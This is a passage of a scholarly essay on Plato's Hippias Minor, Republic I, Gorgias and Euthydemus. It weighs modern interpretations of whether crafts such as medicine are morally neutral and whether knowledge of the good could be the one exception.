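Stefou bases part of his case on word order. Hippias agrees that deceivers are "powerful and wise" in uttering falsehoods, and Socrates then describes them as "wise and powerful" (366a–b). Stefou thinks Socrates puts knowledge first because he believes it determines what a person wishes and therefore what he can do. But in the argument about justice, Socrates reverses the order, calling the better soul "more powerful and wiser" and saying that it does disgraceful things through "power and art". Stefou has better evidence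 at 374c, where Socrates relies on the idea that people want what is good for them when he asks whether Hippias would choose to possess good things or bad ones.

Socrates' examples are the main difficulty for Stefou. Stefou says that a good runner, guided by his knowledge of what is good in a race, will choose only to run well. But Socrates' good runner runs slowly on purpose, and his better doctor deliberately harms her patients. Socrates also allows the man who can't calculate to *wish* to give a false answer, without suggesting that this wish is mistaken. Stefou admits that the *Hippias Minor* doesn't develop the distinction the *Gorgias* draws between doing what one wishes and doing what seems good.

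Stefou also says that the just man's knowledge "deactivates" his power to do shameful things. This claim is stronger than his argument needs, and it doesn't fit Socrates' definition of power, by which Hippias has the power to write Socrates' name even if he never wants to.

Hannan agrees that knowledge must be what keeps a just person from acting unjustly. Power can't do this, since Odysseus has the power both to tell the truth and to lie. She compares the *Meno* (78c–79b), where Socrates objects that virtue can't simply be the power to acquire good things, because people can acquire them unjustly. But ordinary knowledge can't prevent injustice either. Socrates has said that in all the "arts and sciences" the mind that errs voluntarily is better, so a musician's knowledge doesn't stop her from playing out of tune on purpose. Justice would have to be a stronger kind of knowledge, and Hannan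 thinks Plato went on to look for it in the *Protagoras* and the *Republic*.

Hannan infers from Socrates' vocabulary that he is uncomfortable with the thought that knowledge in the full sense could produce injustice. When he asks what justice is, he uses *epistêmê*, "knowledge", but when he describes the soul doing disgraceful things, he says that it acts through power and *technê*, "craft". However, Socrates adds that one or both of these belong to justice, which repeats his earlier suggestion that justice is power, knowledge or both. That sentence makes sense only if "craft" stands for the knowledge he mentioned earlier. According to Stefou, Weiss also thinks that one word simply replaces the other.

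Zenon Culverhouse approaches the problem through the idea of ability in *Plato's Hippias Minor: The Play of Ambiguity* (2021). According to *A Play on Words*, a review of the book in VoegelinView, he thinks Socrates explores the ambiguities in his terms to bring out what Hippias really believes. On this reading, Socrates is both sincere and insincere when he wavers, because he wants to say that people are good only if they have an ability, but can't yet say, as he does in the *Gorgias*, that the unjust man lacks one.

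Culverhouse relies partly on a change in the word for "better", from *ameinôn* to *beltiôn*, and he takes *beltiôn* to mean "morally better". Hoerber relied on the same two words. Weiss's example of the rudder is a problem for both of them, and so is the argument about justice. A moral word would be most useful to Socrates in that argument, but he goes back to *ameinôn* to describe the more powerful and wiser soul.

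Culverhouse is more convincing about what a deceiver has to know. According to VoegelinView, he finds four conditions for deceiving someone. Nothing outside the deceiver may prevent him, he must know that what he says is false, he must know what he is doing, and he must want to speak falsely. A merchant who knows the correct total and announces a higher one clearly meets the second condition, but it is less clear what the third requires. Early in the dialogue (365e), Socrates asks whether deceivers know what they are doing, and Hippias answers that they know very well, and that this is why they do harm. Socrates doesn't ask him to specify what they know. Hippias may mean only that the merchant knows he is overcharging his customer. If so, the merchant needs only arithmetic and a little experience of customers, and he can do wrong voluntarily. But if knowing what he is doing also requires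 knowing that cheating will harm him more than the extra money will help him, Socrates can deny that the merchant knows.

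## Whether a craft has an aim of its own

Aristotle and the defenders of the Socratic paradox can agree that medicine serves a poisoner as well as a healer. Another way to stop the argument is to deny that medicine is neutral. If medicine has health as its own aim, a doctor who poisons someone isn't practising medicine, and we can't infer from her case what a just man would do. Socrates defends a view like this against Thrasymachus in *Republic* I, a few pages after persuading Polemarchus that whoever best guards against a disease is also best at spreading it.

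### The craftsman who never errs

Thrasymachus says that justice is the advantage of the stronger, meaning that rulers make laws for their own benefit and subjects act justly by obeying them. Socrates gets him to admit that rulers sometimes make mistakes. A ruler may then order something that harms himself, and a subject who obeys acts justly, because he obeys, but also not justly, because he doesn't serve the ruler's advantage. Cleitophon suggests that the ruler's advantage is whatever the ruler believes it to be. Thrasymachus rejects this and replies that "no craftsman errs", since a craftsman goes wrong only "when his knowledge abandons him" (340e). On his strict usage, a doctor who misjudges a case is not a doctor in respect of that mistake, and a ruler is not a ruler when he makes a bad law.

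Nawar shows in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic I* (2018) that Thrasymachus' idea of unerring skill was a serious one in Greek medicine, though many readers have taken it for a dodge. Shorey, in his note on the passage, quotes Rousseau's answer to people who say that the mistakes are the doctor's and that medicine itself is infallible. Rousseau replies that medicine should then come without the doctor. But the author of *On Places in Man*, a medical work that survives under Hippocrates' name, claims that medicine is already completely discovered and that knowledge succeeds whenever its owner wishes to use it. The author of another of these works argues that a patient's death is no proof of a doctor's error, because the doctor's work is to diagnose correctly and give the right orders.

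On Nawar's reading, Thrasymachus thinks that anyone who has a craft at a given moment would succeed if he tried to exercise it at that moment. On this view, an archer temporarily loses her craft if somebody knocks her arm as she shoots. Socrates' definition of power in the *Hippias Minor* is more lenient, since he sets aside illness and similar hindrances.

Neither standard excludes the doctor who poisons on purpose. Her knowledge hasn't lapsed, since she succeeds in killing her patient and would have succeeded in curing him if she had tried. So far, Thrasymachus has excluded only the doctor who makes mistakes, and Socrates needs another argument to exclude the poisoner.

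### From never erring to serving the patient

Socrates asks whether the doctor in the strict sense is a moneymaker or a healer of the sick. Thrasymachus chooses the healer, and neither of them raises the possibility that the doctor is a poisoner. Socrates then says that people invented medicine because bodies are defective, but that a craft in the strict sense has no defects and needs nobody to look after it. Medicine therefore seeks the advantage of the body and not its own, as horsemanship seeks the advantage of horses. Since crafts rule over the things they deal with, a ruler in the strict sense likewise seeks the advantage of his subjects, and Thrasymachus agrees very reluctantly.

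Nawar thinks Socrates argues deductively, though readers often suppose that he is generalising from a couple of convenient examples. Nawar quotes Julia Annas, who calls Socrates' arguments here "weak and unconvincing to an amazing degree".

1. Each craft provides something advantageous either to itself or to its object.
2. Each craft is perfect.
3. A perfect craft doesn't provide anything advantageous to itself.
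4. So no craft provides anything advantageous to itself.
5. So each craft provides something advantageous to its object.

This argument is valid, and Thrasymachus more or less supplied the second step when he said that craftsmen never err. Nawar argues that Socrates only has to show what follows from Thrasymachus' own claims. This defends Socrates well as a debater, but the conclusion then binds only people who accept those claims. Someone who thinks that real doctors make mistakes, and that medicine still has a lot to discover, can reject the second step and still hold that a doctor can use medicine to poison.

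Thrasymachus doesn't retract the second step, but replies that only a simpleton would think shepherds fatten their sheep for the sheep's own good. Nawar finds three objections in this reply. A craft that needs no improvement could still bring its practitioner other advantages, such as pay. A craftsman could gain at the expense of the thing he works on. And a craft could benefit someone who is neither the craftsman nor the object, since Greek shepherds often tended other people's flocks. Nawar's modern example is a doctor who works for the benefit of the hospital board or an insurance company.

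The example of the flock's owner shows that the first step overlooks the possibility that a craft benefits a third party, and Nawar concedes that Socrates never fully rules this out. For example, a court doctor who poisons the king's rival with a well-chosen drug benefits the king, but not medicine or the rival.

Nawar suggests a partial answer from the end of Book I, where Socrates says that things have functions and that virtue enables them to perform them well. If part of a sheep's function is to benefit human beings, a shepherd who makes his sheep excellent benefits both them and the people who eat them. This removes the conflict of interest by treating feeding people as part of the sheep's own good. Thrasymachus could make the same argument about a tyrant's subjects if he took their function to be paying taxes.

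### The doctor who works for a fee

Socrates accuses Thrasymachus of failing to keep to the strict sense of "shepherd". A man who looks at his sheep and thinks of a feast, or of the price they will fetch, is thinking as a banqueter or a moneymaker, not as a shepherd. Socrates then separates crafts by the benefits they provide. Medicine provides health, and navigation provides safety at sea. We don't call navigation medicine when sailing improves a pilot's health, and we shouldn't call medicine moneymaking when a doctor earns a fee. Her fee comes from a further craft, wage-earning, which paid craftsmen practise alongside their own (346a–d).

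Critics complain that wage-earning is a strange craft, and that Socrates has admitted a craft that benefits its practitioner. Nawar replies that Thrasymachus is responsible for the oddity, because he insisted that a craft is seen only in its proper results. At most, the exception narrows Socrates' rule that crafts do not benefit their practitioners. This seems a fair reply to Thrasymachus.

But Socrates concedes that the same woman can be both a healer and a moneymaker, and he doesn't find it unusual if she heals people only for the money. He argues that nobody would take on the troubles of ruling without some wage, whether money, honour or escape from a penalty. The worst penalty is to be ruled by someone worse than oneself, so good people hold office out of necessity. On his account, then, a craft can have an aim that its practitioner doesn't share, or shares only in return for a wage.

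Suppose an heir offers our doctor twice her usual fee to make sure his uncle doesn't recover. Medicine still aims at health, and if she accepts, she will stop practising medicine in the strict sense. But she was practising it for the money, and she would now earn more by accepting. Nothing Socrates says about the aim of medicine makes her more likely to refuse, so he hasn't refuted the neutrality claim.

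### Whether the poisoner has only changed her name

The doctor who accepts the heir's money is no longer a doctor in the strict sense, but she still has what we can call knowledge of drugs. She used it yesterday to cure people and uses it today to kill the uncle. What Socrates told Polemarchus about the man who guards against disease is true of anyone with this knowledge, so he could have made the same argument about it. Nawar mentions in a footnote that Socrates might allow medicine to diminish health, citing the passage about Polemarchus' thief, but does not address the difficulty.

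Renaming a treasurer who steals makes just as little difference. He may no longer count as a guardian, but the depositor has still lost his money to a man who knew the treasury from guarding it.

The strict sense does give us a reason to judge a doctor's work by health and not by disease, which Aristotle's account of how doctors understand disease didn't provide. People invented medicine because bodies go wrong, so we can say that the doctor who cures is using her training and the one who kills is abusing it, even if they know the same things. However, not everyone who learns a craft takes on the purpose it was developed for. People developed locks to keep burglars out, but a burglar may train as a locksmith to learn how to break in.

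Socrates tries to tie expertise to goodness more closely at 349b–350c, where he argues that experts don't try to outdo one another. A musician tuning a lyre doesn't want to tighten the strings more than another musician would, and a doctor prescribing food and drink doesn't want to go beyond another doctor. Only the ignorant try to outdo everybody, so Thrasymachus' unjust man, who does the same, resembles them. The Greek verb *pleonektein* can mean both "do better than" and "take advantage of", and Nawar agrees that Socrates probably slides between the two, but adds that Thrasymachus can't easily object, since nobody could hope to improve on a craftsman who never errs.

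Even without the double meaning, the argument wouldn't exclude the poisoner. Two expert poisoners would measure out the same dose, and neither would want to outdo the other by adding more. Their agreement shows there is a right way to kill someone with hemlock, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should.

It is also doubtful that Plato thought every craft aims at something good. Many scholars find this requirement in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates refuses to call cookery and rhetoric crafts and complains that they aim at pleasure. But he also complains that their practitioners can't give a rational account of what they do, and that alone could disqualify cookery and rhetoric as crafts. In the *Sophist*, Plato's main speaker also lists piracy among the crafts, though piracy doesn't seem to do its victims any good.

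Even a craft with a good aim does not always do good. In the *Gorgias* (511e–512b), Socrates describes a pilot who brings his passengers safely across the sea but charges a small fare and behaves modestly, because he can't tell which of them he has helped by not letting them drown. A man with an incurable disease might have been better off drowning. The pilot's craft aims at safety, but judging whether safety is good for a particular passenger takes some other kind of knowledge.

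### The boy who hits his father

The character Gorgias puts the case for neutrality most plainly in Plato's *Gorgias* (456c–457c, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). He has just boasted that he can persuade patients to take medicine when their doctors have failed, and that a crowd would appoint an orator as its physician before a doctor. He then imagines a young man who trains at a wrestling school, learns to box, and goes home and strikes his father and mother. Gorgias says we shouldn't hate the trainers or expel them from the city, because they taught the young man to fight so that he could defend himself against enemies and wrongdoers, and he turned his strength and skill to the opposite use. He concludes that neither the teachers nor the art is wicked. He says the same of rhetoric, and holds that if an orator uses his power unfairly, the orator should be punished.

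Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense* (2010), thinks Gorgias offers a poor excuse for teachers whose pupils misuse rhetoric. Boxing teachers escape blame because their pupils hardly ever beat up their parents, but Gorgias wouldn't need to defend rhetoric if orators didn't often abuse it. Gorgias says that teachers pass on rhetoric for just use, but he doesn't mention doing anything to ensure it. Barney quotes Olympiodorus, an ancient commentator on the dialogue, who says that such teachers would be blameless if they told their pupils not to use rhetoric badly, but that they give no such warning. She also recalls the friend in *Republic* I who lends his weapons and goes mad. Returning them would be wrong even though it wouldn't give him any new wish to hurt people.

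Barney's objections are convincing, but they concern the teacher's responsibility. They help Gorgias on whether the art itself is neutral, because the more often orators misuse rhetoric, the clearer it is that learning rhetoric doesn't settle what a man will do with it. Gorgias calls the abuse an improper use of the art. Yet a boxer who hits his father may throw a perfect punch. The punch is improper because it is unjust, and boxing lessons don't teach whom it is just to hit.

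Socrates also argues from Gorgias' admission that a pupil who doesn't know what is just and unjust will learn it from him (460a–c). He points out that a man who has learned building is a builder, and that the same holds for music and medicine. By the same principle, a man who has learned what is just is just. The just man does what is just and wishes to do it, so he will never wish to act unjustly. It follows that Gorgias' pupils will never misuse rhetoric, although Gorgias had earlier explained whom to punish when they do.

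Socrates' comparisons with building and medicine don't show that learning about justice is enough to make someone just, any more than the comparison with letters did in Xenophon. A man who has learned building is a builder even if he skimps on the foundations to save money, but nobody calls a man just if he cheats people while knowing how to treat them fairly.

Gorgias' follower Polus breaks in at this point and says that Gorgias agreed to teach justice only because he was ashamed not to. Socrates offers to take back anything they have wrongly admitted, and says that getting to the truth will need a long conversation. If Polus is right that an orator needn't know what is just, the contradiction disappears. But Polus doesn't challenge the step from knowing what is just to being just, which is the one that would separate justice from building.

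Even if Socrates' argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that rhetoric has an aim of its own. Gorgias' pupils would be harmless because they had learned justice as well as rhetoric. Likewise, a boxer who had learned justice wouldn't hit his father, but his boxing skill would be the same as that of a boxer who hadn't.

### Wealth, health and the clever rogue

In Plato's *Euthydemus* (280b–281e), Socrates asks a boy called Cleinias what makes people happy. They list good things, including wealth, health, beauty, high position and courage. Socrates argues that owning such things isn't enough, since a carpenter with tools and wood gains nothing from them if he does no carpentry. People must also use what they own rightly, because using a thing wrongly does more harm than leaving it alone. In woodwork, knowledge of carpentry brings about the right use, and Cleinias agrees that knowledge does the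 same for wealth and health.

Socrates infers that a man without sense is better off poor, weak and obscure, because he will do less, make fewer mistakes and so be less miserable. The same holds if he is cowardly, idle, slow or dim of sight. When ignorance guides the things we call good, they are worse than their opposites, "according as they are more capable of ministering to their evil guide". He concludes that these things are worth nothing in themselves, and that only wisdom is good and only ignorance is bad.

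Barney thinks that Plato here accepts a principle his critics treated as absurd, that whatever can do harm isn't really good. Aristotle assumes the opposite when he defends rhetoric. Their disagreement about the word "good" hardly affects whether a craft is neutral, since both agree that a strong man can do more damage than a weak one.

Socrates counts carpentry as knowledge that guides the use of dangerous possessions, not as one of those possessions, so he has not yet said that a craft does harm when wisdom is missing. But carpentry is only knowledge of how to use wood to make a good bed or a good gallows. Later in the dialogue (288e–289b), Socrates treats crafts much as he treated wealth. He says that knowing how to turn rocks into gold would be worthless unless we also knew how to use the gold, and that even knowing how to make people immortal would be no benefit unless we knew how to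 use immortality.

In Book VII of the *Republic* (518d–519b), Socrates says that intelligence never loses its power but becomes useful or harmful depending on which way it is turned. He has been comparing education to turning a prisoner round in a cave to face the light. The prisoner can already see but is looking the wrong way, so the teacher doesn't have to give him sight. A clever rogue, for example, sees very sharply whatever he has set his mind on and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness". Pleasures such as eating and drinking pull his attention downwards like lead weights. If someone had cut these weights off in childhood, the same man would have seen the truth just as sharply.

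The rogue resembles Aristotle's clever man, who reaches his goal whether it is noble or not. Plato is bolder in one respect, because he supposes that the rogue has the same power that could have made him wise. For Plato, more cleverness would make the rogue worse rather than correct his aims.

### What could make knowledge of the good an exception

Together, these passages suggest that ordinary skills and talents are neutral, and that knowledge of the good is the one exception. Someone who had it would not misuse it and would know how to use everything else. Socrates never states the whole position in one place, so its defenders have to work out what could give this knowledge such an unusual power.

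If the same knowledge covers what is best for people and what is worse for them, as Socrates supposes in the *Phaedo*, then knowledge of the good does not work in only one direction. Someone who knew what is good for his neighbours would also know how to ruin them. Unlike other skills, this knowledge would have to determine whether he helps or ruins them.

Knowledge of the good might differ from navigation and goldmaking because of its subject. A pilot can know how to navigate without knowing whether it is good to save a passenger, and a goldmaker can know how to make gold without knowing what to do with it. Someone who knows the good can answer such questions, so they have no further purpose to bring in from outside. (Aristotle makes a similar point about wisdom when he argues that no higher knowledge could divert it.) But a person can know the answer and not act on it, as when a man knows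 that his dinner guests matter more than a fourth glass of wine but pours the wine anyway.

Socrates would reply, as he does in support of the Socratic paradox, that everyone already wants what is good, so the rogue would want it once he learned what it is. But not everyone already wants strangers to be healthy, and learning medicine doesn't make anyone want it. This would make knowledge of the good a real exception, though the comparison of pleasures to lead weights in *Republic* VII raises a difficulty for this view. If pleasures can drag a man's attention away from the truth, he seems to have some desires that don't depend on his opinion about what is good.

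Book VII contains the beginnings of another explanation. Socrates says that the soul's eye can turn towards the light only if the whole soul turns with it. A greedy man therefore can't acquire knowledge of the good while remaining greedy. This would make everyone who has the knowledge trustworthy, but perhaps for the wrong reason. If a bank hired only people who had already proved honest, all its cashiers would be honest, but their work would not have made them so. On this account, early training produces much of the trustworthiness that Socrates elsewhere attributes to knowledge, which brings Plato closer to Aristotle.

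It is also hard to say what this knowledge is about. When Socrates returns to the question in the *Euthydemus* (292b–e), he and Cleinias have agreed that some kind of knowledge is the only good. Wealth, freedom and tranquillity are neither good nor bad in themselves, so the art of politics must benefit people by making them wise. But it does not teach them cobbling or carpentry, and if it teaches them only to make other people wise, who will in turn make others wise, nobody ever learns anything in particular. Socrates compares the search to falling into a labyrinth and finding oneself back at the entrance.

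Roochnik concludes in *Of Art and Wisdom* that wisdom can't become a craft, and that Socrates compares the two to show where the comparison fails. That would explain why we can't learn from doctors and archers how a wise man will behave, but it doesn't explain why wisdom should govern what a person wants.

We also risk making knowledge of the good an exception to the capacity for opposites merely by definition. Early in his conversation with Cleinias (*Euthydemus* 280a), Socrates says that wisdom could never err, since otherwise it would no longer be wisdom. Thrasymachus defended his claim that craftsmen never err in the same way. If we say that every clever person who does wrong didn't *really* know what was good, we have only narrowed the meaning of "wisdom". This makes him no more likely to behave well, just as refusing to call the poisoner a doctor made her no less likely to poison.

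A defender of Socrates can avoid this by using a sign of knowledge other than good behaviour, such as the ability to explain oneself under questioning. But an executor might explain perfectly why cheating his niece would be bad for her and worse for him, and answer every objection as well as Socrates could have. If he then cheated her, the defender would have to find a question he couldn't answer, or admit that knowledge of the good can be misused like any other knowledge.
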